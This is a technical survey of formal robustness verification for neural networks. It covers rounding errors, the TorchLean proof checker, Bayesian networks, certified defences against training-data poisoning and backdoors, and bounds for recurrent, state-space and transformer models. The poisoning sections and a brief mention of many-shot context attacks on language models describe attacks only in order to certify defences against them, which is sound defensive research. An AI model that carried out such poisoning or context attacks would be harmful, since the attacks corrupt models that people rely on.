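Even on networks trained for certification, the best verifier sometimes runs out of time. For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network had a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%, both higher than for any certified network in the earlier training comparisons. A wider version reached 85.37% clean accuracy but only 60.28% certified accuracy. It may still be at least as robust, because the verifier left 14.33%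 of its images undecided. Its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the standard network.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. The verifier may therefore round a lower bound up past the true minimum, and the deployed network may also compute a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

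Rounding interval ends outwards solves the first problem for intervals. It also covers the deployed network if that network performs the same operations in the same order, because each rounded result then stays between the two rounded ends. The guarantee does not extend to networks that add numbers in a different order, as often happens on graphics processors.

Linear bounds need more care because they rely on exact cancellation. In real arithmetic, (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) equals 2x₁. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10⁹, representable numbers near 10⁹ are 64 apart, so the two brackets round to 10⁹ and −10⁹, and the sum is 0 instead of 2. Errors in ordinary networks are usually far smaller, but they can still determine the result when two class scores are almost equal.

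Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit such errors to refute robustness claims about verified networks. According to *TorchLean*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argued in 2025 that the problem is still open for deployed networks, because a verifier that is sound for real numbers may not be sound for the program that runs.

The competition ran into the same problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore also published scores that allowed counterexamples to miss by up to 10⁻⁶, which swapped NNV and nnenum in the ranking. Only this second scoring penalised the false proofs on CIFAR-100 and on the benchmark with hidden counterexamples.

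For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input of a counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed set. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise another tool's proof. The organisers compute the output with one fixed version of a standard program, which makes the results reproducible, although the reference values are still rounded. In the long run, they want tools to supply proofs that others can check.

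### What TorchLean proves

TorchLean works towards such proofs in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core, the kernel, checks every step. A user defines a network once, as a graph of operations with an exact mathematical meaning, and TorchLean uses this graph to run, differentiate and bound the network. This avoids a common error, in which converting between file formats changes the network before verification.

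For intervals, the main theorem is a formal version of the composition argument for interval extensions. The guarantees are stronger for some parts than for others.

| Part | Basis |
|---|---|
| Interval and linear bounds, for selected operations | Theorem |
| Backpropagation over real numbers, given a correct derivative for each operation | Theorem |
| Translation of programs into graphs | Theorem for a limited class of programs |
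| 32-bit arithmetic model, compared with rounded real arithmetic | Theorem, if no overflow or invalid value occurs |
| Bounds from external verifiers | Separate check of each certificate |
| Agreement of actual processors with the arithmetic model | Assumption |

TorchLean checks certificates from α,β-CROWN without having to prove that the tool itself is correct. The tool can search for good slopes and multipliers by any method, then output a certificate with the intervals, lines, α and β values it found. Lean recomputes the bounds step by step and rejects the certificate if they do not match.

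The bounds that TorchLean computes itself are still weak. On 30 robustness problems for MNIST networks, it proved none with interval bounds and 6 with its version of CROWN, while an external α-CROWN program found bounds for 13. Even those 6 are not theorems in the strictest sense, because Lean ran the checks in the machine's floating-point arithmetic for speed, which its kernel cannot verify.

Using the exact model of 32-bit arithmetic instead is much slower. In an experiment with a neural controller, one stage of the search for states that violate the stability conditions took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with the exact model, a slowdown of roughly 80,000 times.

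## Neural networks with uncertain weights

The network certificates so far each cover one fixed set of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, because limited data usually leave many sets of weights plausible. Training updates a prior distribution with the data to get a posterior. The posterior can't be computed exactly in practice, so software approximates it, often with an independent normal distribution for each weight. To make a prediction, the network averages its outputs over this approximate posterior.

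Interval methods can handle uncertain weights as well as uncertain inputs. But a normally distributed weight can take any value, so no finite box contains every possible network. Bounds over a finite box can therefore support only a statement about probability.

### Probabilistic safety and the averaged prediction

Let S be a set of acceptable outputs, such as those where the correct class has the highest score. Probabilistic safety is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior keeps its output in S for every input in the box T:

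P_safe(T, S) = Prob_w( f_w(x) ∈ S for all x ∈ T ).

The robustness of the averaged prediction is a different property from the one P_safe measures, and neither implies the other. Suppose the posterior consists of ten equally likely networks, each wrong at one input in T, and no two are wrong at the same input. No network is safe on all of T, so P_safe is 0. But at least nine networks are right at every input in T, and if they are all confident, the averaged prediction is right on all of T.

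The opposite can also happen. Suppose there are three equally likely networks and two classes. Two networks give the correct class a probability of 0.55 throughout T, and the third gives it 0.05. P_safe is 2/3, but the averaged probability is only 0.38, so the averaged prediction is wrong. The same distinction between guarantees for sampled functions and guarantees for their average applies to Gaussian process classifiers.

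*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives one link between the two. If an output is never negative and S requires it to exceed a positive number a, its average is at least a · P_safe at every input in T. The printed statement omits the first condition. For example, if at least 90% of the networks give the correct class a probability above 0.6 throughout T, the averaged probability is at least 0.54. With two classes, this also certifies the averaged prediction, because 0.54 is above 0.5.

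### Boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound on P_safe in five steps:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior.
2. Put a box around it, with wider intervals for more uncertain weights.
3. Propagate the input box and the weight box through the network together.
4. Keep the weight box if the resulting output box lies inside S.
5. Repeat, then add up the probability of the boxes kept, counting any overlap once.

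Because the weights are now intervals, each term w·z in a layer is a product of two intervals, and we bound it with the four-corner product rule. Adding these products and the interval for the constant gives the input interval of the next activation function. Wicker and colleagues also derive a version with linear bounds, which encloses each product between planes.

Every network in a kept box is safe, so the total probability of these boxes cannot exceed P_safe. If the weights are independent and normal, with means μ_j and standard deviations σ_j, a box with sides [l_j, u_j] has the probability

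product over j of [Φ((u_j − μ_j)/σ_j) − Φ((l_j − μ_j)/σ_j)],

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

Take the smallest possible network, y = wx, where w has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Let x lie in [0.9, 1.1], and call the output safe if y is at least 0.5. The weight box [0.7, 1.3] reaches three standard deviations either side of the mean. The product rule gives

[0.7, 1.3] · [0.9, 1.1] = [0.63, 1.43].

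The whole interval is above 0.5, so the box is safe. The box has probability 0.9973, so P_safe is at least 0.997. The exact value is higher, about 0.999996, because every weight above 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 is safe.

### Why the bound weakens as weights multiply

Now replace w with a product of several independent weights, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. With two weights, the box [0.7, 1.3]² already fails, because 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.441. The table shows the largest safe box centred on the means.

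| Weights multiplied | Reach of the box, in standard deviations | Bound on P_safe | Actual P_safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.44 | 0.99999 | 0.999996 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 0.978 | 0.9998 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 0.79 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.0002 | 0.95 |

The interval rules are exact here, since each variable occurs only once. The bound is poor because the whole box must be safe, including the corner where all ten weights are at their lowest. That combination is very unlikely, but allowing for it forces the box to be narrow in every direction, and the probability that all ten weights fall inside it is tiny.

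The number of weights also matters if their boxes keep a fixed width. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that a box of three standard deviations contains all of 1,000 weights with a probability below 0.08. Drawing more boxes doesn't solve this, because the number required grows exponentially. Widening the box to 4.4 standard deviations is enough to contain 1,000 weights with 99% probability, and 5.7 is enough for a million. But the verifier then has to prove safety for the wider box, and in a deep network the intervals quickly become too loose for that.

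### Experiments and a coding error

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden neurons. One property required that descending remain the best advice throughout a region of encounters. With 10,500 sampled weight boxes, intervals gave a lower bound of 0.974 in 136 seconds, and linear bounds gave 0.980 in 723 seconds. On MNIST, they reported a probability above 0.9 for more than half of 100 images, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and a radius of 0.001.

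These figures are unreliable. The method is sound, but Batten and colleagues found that the published code overestimates P_safe because it combines the boxes separately for each weight and only then multiplies the probabilities. Suppose one safe box contains all cases where two weights are both below their means, and another contains all cases where both are above. Each box has a probability of 1/4, so the total is 1/2. The boxes together cover every value of each weight, so the code would return 1.

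Batten and colleagues corrected the code and compared the corrected version with two methods that adapt the size of each box. Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE) enlarges a box in steps until the verifier can no longer prove it safe. Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE) also stretches the box further in directions that, according to the network's gradient, do not make the output less safe. In the ten-weight example, larger weights never make the output less safe, so each interval could extend upwards without limit, which would raise the bound from 0.0002 to 0.035.

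The table gives the average lower bound on P_safe, in percent, with the same number of verifier calls for each method.

| MNIST network | Radius | Fixed boxes, corrected | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| 1 layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| 2 layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| 2 layers of 256 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 2 layers of 512 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
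| 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adaptive boxes help most on the networks with one hidden layer, and nothing helps on the largest network. Most of these networks came from the 2020 work and have very little weight uncertainty, with standard deviations of about 0.00001. Batten and colleagues trained the network with two layers of 50 units themselves, and its standard deviations are about a hundred times larger.

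The paper also tests a CIFAR-10 network in which only the last three layers are Bayesian, and GIE raises the bound from 22.0% to 35.6%. The listed input radius is 0, so this result covers uncertainty in the weights but no change to the image. A proposition in the paper states that, for the same sampled weights, neither new method can do worse than fixed boxes. This holds for PIE, which starts from the fixed box, but not always for GIE, which starts from a larger box that can fail where the fixed box would have passed.

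Sampling whole networks avoids the problem of many weights if a small risk of error is acceptable. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) samples networks to estimate the probability to a chosen level of confidence. For example, if 500 independently drawn networks all pass a sound verifier, P_safe is at least 0.994 with 95% confidence. If the allowed risk of error is only one in a million, the bound falls to 0.973. Neither bound depends on the number of weights. Weight boxes remove the risk of error, but for large networks their lower bound on P_safe is often much smaller, or zero.

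Sampling also works during training. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) describes a 2021 method that draws several sets of weights and applies IBP to each resulting ordinary network. The paper uses a similar reduction to ordinary networks to train variational autoencoders, which encode each input as a probability distribution.

### Bounding the average

Weight boxes can also bound the averaged prediction. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) bounds the output on each weight box and averages these bounds, weighting each by its box's probability. Suppose one box has a probability of 0.9, and the networks in it give a class a probability between 0.7 and 0.95 for every input in T. The remaining networks could give that class any probability from 0 to 1. The averaged probability therefore lies between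 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955.

They used such bounds to prove that a two-class network gives a speed limit sign a probability of at least 0.81 when every pixel can change by up to 2/255. For a nonsense sign, they proved that neither class's probability exceeds 0.75 anywhere in the box, which certifies that the network remains uncertain. The same work adds upper bounds on P_safe, which the 2020 method lacked.

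*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) avoids weight boxes by averaging over the weights one layer at a time. In the example y = wx, the average of w is 1, so the average output is x, which lies in [0.9, 1.1]. With ten independent weights, the average of their product is still 1, so the range is the same. The bound no longer depends on the unlikely case where all the weights are low.

A ReLU makes the average harder to compute, but for independent normal weights and fixed inputs, the value entering a neuron is normal too. If it has mean m and standard deviation s, the average after the ReLU is

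m · Φ(m/s) + s · φ(m/s),

where φ is the standard normal density. With m = 0 and s = 1, this is 0.399. Both m and s depend on the outputs of the previous layer, so Adams and colleagues bound the formula with linear functions and work backwards from the output to the input. They use different linear functions in different regions, because a single one would be too loose over all the values a normal variable can take.

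The BNN-DP paper compares its method with a 2021 method by Berrada and colleagues that cuts off each weight's distribution at three or five standard deviations. In a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, the cutoff at three standard deviations covers only 0.1% of the posterior. The table shows the average width of the bounds on the predicted output of a robot arm model with 256 neurons per layer.

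| Hidden layers | Input radius | BNN-DP | Cut-off at 3 deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 24.7 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 2,715.9 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 69.488 | 21,877,545.4 |

BNN-DP gives far tighter bounds in every row, and it covers the whole posterior. But its bounds also get looser with depth, even though the input box is 20 times smaller for three layers than for one.

On MNIST, BNN-DP could certify an average radius of 0.015 for one layer of 64 neurons and 0.0032 for three layers, compared with 0.0102 and 0.0016 for the other method. These radii are much smaller than the 0.1 to 0.4 used for interval-trained networks with fixed weights. On small convolutional networks, the cut-off method reached radii up to twice as large, but only for its part of the posterior.

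### Bounding every model that poisoned data could produce

Weight intervals can also bound the effect of a poisoning attack, in which someone changes part of the training data to damage the finished model. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) computes an interval for each weight that contains every value the attack could produce. The intervals have no probabilities attached, so the certificate has to hold for every network whose weights lie within them.

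Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, follows ordinary training step by step. The weight intervals start with zero width, since the attacker does not control the starting weights. For each batch of data, the method then does the following:

1. Bound every example's gradient over the current weight intervals, once with the original example and once with any permitted change to it.
2. For each weight, add up the bounds for the original examples, then include the n changes that could move the sum furthest.
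3. Subtract the resulting gradient interval, times the learning rate, from the weight interval.

If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must also clip each gradient to a maximum size, because otherwise a single example could move the weights without limit. After training, the method propagates the weight box together with a test input. If the resulting score intervals pass the usual certificate test, no permitted attack can change the prediction for that input.

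The intervals can grow much faster than the attacker's real influence. Take a model with a single weight θ that always predicts θ, and the loss (θ − y)²/2, whose gradient is θ − y. Let the learning rate be 0.1, and let the attacker shift one label in each batch of 100 by up to 1. If the batch average is ȳ, the real update is

θ − 0.1(θ − ȳ) = 0.9θ + 0.1ȳ,

which shrinks any earlier difference in θ by a tenth. Because of the dependency problem, the interval rules enlarge it by a tenth instead.

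| Training steps | Actual width of the range of θ | Width from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 276 |

Collecting the terms in θ first would remove the looseness here, but the gradients of a real network do not simplify so easily. Having many weights also causes a wrapping effect, because step 2 can use different poisoned examples for different weights, while a real attacker must choose one set for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Larger batches help because n limits the number of poisoned examples per batch.

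Their most encouraging results come from fine-tuning only the last part of a network. In one test, they fine-tuned a classifier that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 images, half of them showing a condition missing from the earlier training. An attacker could change only the labels of these new images. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning until about 600 labels per batch were changed. Backdoor attacks, which also alter the test image, were harder to rule out. Even with clean training data, a test-time change of 0.009 per pixel brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50%.

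On MNIST with changed labels, Abstract Gradient Training beat randomized smoothing only when there were few changes. It never beat Deep Partition Aggregation, which trained 3,000 models on separate parts of the data and took a vote, so that each poisoned example affected only one model. However, Abstract Gradient Training usually took less than twice as long as training one model, and it analyses the model a developer already plans to use instead of replacing it with an ensemble.

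Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extend the approach to privacy guarantees for individual examples and to the removal of training examples, which matters when people ask for their data to be deleted. They also tighten the weight intervals with mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method that handles both yes-or-no choices and continuous quantities.

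*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the attack, all the training steps and the final test into a single optimisation problem. This formulation keeps the connections between steps that intervals lose, and solving the problem gives both the worst possible attack and an exact certificate. Intervals still supply the initial bounds that the solver needs.

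The experiments used models with a single linear layer and at most 320 training examples. On an artificial dataset with 100 training points, the solver could find the worst attack and prove it was the worst within an hour only when up to five labels were changed. For larger attacks it still returned a sound bound. The earlier interval-based methods could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% in any setting tested, partly because one poisoned example has much more influence in a small dataset. Like the interval certificates, the exact ones assume fixed starting weights and a fixed order of the training data, so training again with a different random seed requires a new certificate.

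## Sequence models that read inputs of any length

The networks certified so far take inputs of a fixed size, such as an image of 784 pixels. Text can be of any length, and some models read it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time while updating a fixed-size list of numbers called the state. These include recurrent networks, such as the LSTM and the GRU, and newer state-space models, such as Mamba. IBP can bound the state with a box and update the box at every token, which takes the same amount of computation each time. But after thousands of updates, the box may be too wide to certify anything. Xie and Alanwar found that whether this happens depends mainly on how the model transforms its state from one token to the next.

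### A box around a word

Interval certification of text began with classifiers for inputs of a given length. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who can replace every word in a text with one of up to eight similar words. A typical film review in the IMDB dataset then has about 10³¹ variants, too many to check one by one.

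A network represents each word by a vector. For each position in the text, Jia and colleagues start IBP from the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the allowed words. This box can be loose even before the first layer. For example, if the only allowed words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box also contains (1, 1), which may not belong to any word. Jia and colleagues therefore train an extra layer that rearranges the word vectors so that boxes fit them better.

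Their networks trained with interval bounds were 75% accurate on IMDB when an attack searched for the worst substitutions, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on randomly altered texts. The certified accuracy may be lower. The networks, which included convolutional networks and LSTMs, were small by today's standards. In the same year, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) used interval training to protect against synonym substitutions and character changes. Its networks had the highest accuracy on two datasets of short texts when the researchers checked every allowed variant.

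These certificates cover one text of known length. An attacker may also control the text before it, as in attacks that fill a language model's context with many harmful examples. A certificate for a model with unlimited context should therefore hold for altered context of any length.

### When the state only shrinks

Each number in Mamba's state, called a channel, follows the rule

h ← ah + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old value remains, and u is the new contribution. Both depend on the current and the three preceding inputs to the layer, but not on h.

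Suppose a and u lie in known intervals at every step. Since a is never negative, raising h before a step can't lower it afterwards. The highest possible state at one step therefore leads to the highest possible state at the next, and likewise for the lowest. Both ends of the interval stay attainable, so no looseness builds up over time. Xie and Alanwar call this exactness in time. It also holds for minGRU, a simplified GRU whose gate depends only on the input, and for real-valued S4D-type state-space models, where a is fixed.

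The dependency problem still arises within each step because a and u depend on the same tokens. In deeper layers, their inputs also come from boxes that are already loose. To measure the total looseness, Xie and Alanwar divided the drop in IBP's lower bound on the class lead by the largest drop in the lead that a tiny perturbation can actually cause. In networks with ordinary training, this ratio ranged from about 500 to 178,000, but it changed by a factor of only 0.69 to 1.06 when the context grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens. Interval training reduced the ratio to about 2.

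### When the state rotates

Some state-space models use complex numbers, which rotate pairs of state values as well as shrinking them. The wrapping effect then returns at every token. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two state values and one uncertain input x, which can be anywhere in [−ε, ε] at each step:

h₁ ← 0.6h₁ + 0.6h₂ + 0.5x
h₂ ← −0.6h₁ + 0.6h₂ + 0.5x.

Apart from the input, each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.6√2, or about 0.849. The input adds at most ε/√2 to the length, so starting from zero the length never exceeds

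(ε/√2)/(1 − 0.849) ≈ 4.67ε.

IBP uses the absolute values of the weights, so if both intervals have half-width r, the next half-width is 0.6r + 0.6r + 0.5ε = 1.2r + 0.5ε. After t steps the half-width is 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1), which grows without limit.

A disk avoids this because it stays a disk when rotated. Its radius is multiplied by 0.849 and then grows by ε/√2 for the new input. All figures below are multiples of ε.

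| Steps | True half-width of h₁ | Disk radius | Box half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.51 | 3.76 | 12.98 |
| 50 | 3.03 | 4.67 | about 22,700 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 4.67 | about 207 million |

The disk includes unreachable states because each new input moves the state along a line segment, and the method replaces that segment with a disk. Xie and Alanwar prove that if the rotation angles do not depend on the input, the disk's radius is at most π/2 (about 1.57) times the distance from its centre to the farthest reachable state. No constant limit holds for angles that depend on the input. Even when the π/2 limit holds, the disk can be much too wide in a single direction. If the input moves the state only vertically, for example, the disk also allows horizontal movement.

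They tested both shapes on two trained S4D networks that use complex numbers, with the same weights and documents for both shapes. With boxes, the looseness ratio was about 10⁶⁵ on a review without any context, and with 1,024 tokens of context the bounds exceeded the largest number the computer could represent on almost every review. With disks, the ratio stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length. At a radius of 10⁻⁸, disks certified 89% of the reviews for one network and 93.5% for the other, even in the limit of an infinitely long context.

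### When gates depend on the state

LSTMs and GRUs compute their gates and new contributions from the previous state, using weights of both signs. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units by putting the 2 × 2 rotation above inside the hyperbolic tangent. The effect of old inputs on the real state again fades, and the state's spread stays proportional to ε. But the computed intervals grow by a factor of about 1.2 per step until the hyperbolic tangent, whose values lie between −1 and 1, stops the growth. For every ε above zero, the interval for each unit ends up at least 0.94 wide. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the intervals take 90 steps to reach half that width.

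Trained LSTMs and GRUs behaved similarly. On a typical review, the true effect of a small change shrank over time, but the interval bound on that effect grew by a factor of 1.17 to 2.3 per token, depending on the network and layer. A change of 10⁻¹⁰ in one token's vector made the bounds nearly useless within 25 to 44 tokens. Interval bounds could not certify any change to a token 128 or more positions before the end.

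Tighter methods work over longer distances. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, still worked well at a distance of 64 tokens, but each bound took almost three minutes. Zonotopes also worked over longer distances when they could keep more error terms. Xie and Alanwar leave open whether any fixed-size description can track gated cells indefinitely.

### One box for every context length

For a channel with a below 1, the box settles down, so its final position can be computed directly instead of stepping through the context. Let a have centre a^c, radius a^r and upper end a^hi, and let u have centre u^c and radius u^r. A state interval with centre c and radius r becomes one with

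c′ = a^c c + u^c and r′ = a^hi r + a^r |c| + u^r.

The terms in r′ cover the old uncertainty, the uncertainty in a and the uncertainty in u. Setting c′ = c and r′ = r gives the steady state:

c* = u^c/(1 − a^c) and r* = (a^r |c*| + u^r)/(1 − a^hi).

For example, let a lie in [0.4, 0.6] and u in [0.9, 1.1]. Then c* = 1/0.5 = 2 and r* = (0.2 + 0.1)/0.4 = 0.75, so the steady-state box is [1.25, 2.75]. Any state in this box stays in it, whatever values a and u take in these intervals. The true long-run range is [1.5, 2.75], so the box's upper end is exact and its lower end is slightly loose.

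This box covers the limit of an infinite context but not every finite context. The model starts from h = 0, and after one token its state lies in [0.9, 1.1], below the box. To cover every context length, including zero, the box must also contain the states the model passes through, starting from h = 0. In this example, [0, 2.75] is enough.

When the tokens in a context differ, so do the intervals at each step. Xie and Alanwar therefore take a fixed passage, such as 1,024 tokens of licence text, and consider any number of copies of it placed before a review. The words in each copy can change independently. One pass through the passage combines its steps into a single update for c and r, which settles in the same way. The first layer's boxes serve as inputs to the second. Xie and Alanwar then run IBP on the review, starting from the last state boxes, and apply the usual certificate test to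 the class scores. The amount of computation depends on the lengths of the passage and the review, but not on the number of copies.

The certificate does not cover other passages. Xie and Alanwar also derive a certificate for contexts made up of any tokens from a given set, in any order, but in their tests it was useful mainly when the set contained a single token.

Covering every length also makes the box much wider. At a radius of 10⁻⁸ on networks with ordinary training, the infinite-context version certified 84% to 93.5% of the reviews, while the version that covers every number of copies certified at most 0.5%.

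### Training Mamba and minGRU

Xie and Alanwar trained networks to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative. An attacker could replace any word in the review or the context with a similar one. The networks had only two layers of width 64 and no pretraining. In a first study, they used standard interval training on reviews of up to 512 tokens. The table shows percentages averaged over three training runs.

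| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, review alone | Certified, 4,096 tokens of context | Certified, infinite context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 61.7 | 47.6 | 18.0 | 3.8 |
| minGRU | 67.6 | 52.3 | 22.7 | 1.5 |
| S4D, real numbers | 64.2 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 39.8 |

These models are poor classifiers. One Mamba run and one S4D run gave the same answer for almost every review, and the LSTMs and GRUs gave the same answer for every review. Since Jia and colleagues had trained LSTMs successfully with interval bounds, the training procedure may be partly responsible. Four of the five criteria that Xie and Alanwar had set in advance were not met, so they stopped this line of work as planned.

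The loss of certificates in Mamba and minGRU has an interesting cause. In both, the factor 1 − a, which sets how fast a channel forgets, also scales its new contributions. Take the simple channel

h ← ah + (1 − a)x, with x in [−1, 1].

After n tokens its radius is 1 − aⁿ. With a = 0.9999, the radius is only 0.05 after 512 tokens but approaches 1 as the context grows. Training on short reviews can therefore lower the interval loss by slowing channels, without making the network more robust to long contexts. The S4D networks lack this factor, so slowing a channel does not help them in the same way.

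To test this explanation, Xie and Alanwar looked at reviews that lost their certificate in an infinite context but that the network still classified correctly. Replacing the final radius of each slow channel with its radius after a single passage restored 92% of these certificates for Mamba and 71% for minGRU. In many other cases, the long context changed the prediction even without word substitutions, so a tighter bound could not have helped.

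A second study increased the perturbations more gradually, computed part of the training loss from the box that covers every number of copies, and limited each channel's memory to about 512 tokens. The minGRU networks then reached 83.7% clean accuracy and had certificates for every number of copies on 72.2% of the reviews, 2.8 points lower than for the review alone. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates, but its clean accuracy averaged 9.9 points lower than with the gradual schedule alone, and two of three runs ended below 78%.

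The minGRU result is less impressive than it looks, because a network that forgets distant text is easy to certify against changes to that text. When 4,096 neutral tokens followed a review, the networks with limited memory kept no detectable trace of the review. On a separate task that required remembering information, only the limit of 2,048 tokens, twice the span the task needed, preserved both the certificates and most of the memory.

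### Transformers

Most large language models are transformers, which compare each token directly with others instead of compressing everything into a fixed-size state. This step, called attention, multiplies vectors from two tokens to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average vectors from the tokens. When the inputs are uncertain, computing both the scores and the average involves multiplying uncertain quantities together.

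Bounding each attention weight separately loses the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Suppose two tokens each have a score in [0, 1], so each weight lies in [0.269, 0.731]. If both tokens carry the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, but the interval rules give [0.538, 1.462]. Such errors compound from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried IBP on BERT, a transformer widely used to classify text, and got no usable result because the bounds grew exponentially with depth.

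Work on transformers has therefore relied mostly on linear bounds. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first such verifier for networks with attention, and enclosed each product of two uncertain quantities between a pair of planes. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improved on this by noting that two different upper planes are available. For x and y in [0, 1], both xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y hold, and so does any weighted average of the two, such as

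xy ≤ (x + y)/2.

This average gives an upper bound of 0 on xy − (x + y)/2, while the plane x alone gives 1/2. Gradient methods can tune the weight in the average for each product, just as they tune the slope of a ReLU's lower bound.

Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers with up to six layers, including the compact model TinyBERT, by perturbing one word vector at a time. With one layer, the new method certified about the same radius as the 2020 verifier, but with six layers it certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large. Liu and colleagues say transformer verification is still at a very early stage.

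### How far this is from a deployed language model

Xie and Alanwar certify networks that have two narrow layers and give one of two answers. Deployed language models have billions of parameters and write long answers, and each token they generate becomes part of the next input. Xie and Alanwar's certificates cover word substitutions but not inserted or deleted text, and they assume exact arithmetic, while deployed networks use rounded arithmetic.

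In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verification to parts of several open language models, including GPT-2 from 2019. They wanted to certify how closely a simpler, more interpretable network matches part of the original when words change. The verifiers could not handle a whole model, and bounds carried through attention layers often became too loose to be useful. Ladner and Althoff therefore ran altered sentences through GPT-2, enclosed the resulting values at each layer in a set, and verified each layer separately on its set.

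This proves a property of one layer for the values in the set, but it doesn't prove that every allowed sentence produces values in the set. To connect the layers, each block's output box would have to fit inside the next block's input box. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the set that could be verified was about five times too small, even after the simpler network was retrained to make it easier to verify.

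Tighter bounds alone would not solve the problem. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, the model's most likely next token changed in 21% of cases, so in those cases there was no stable prediction to certify.
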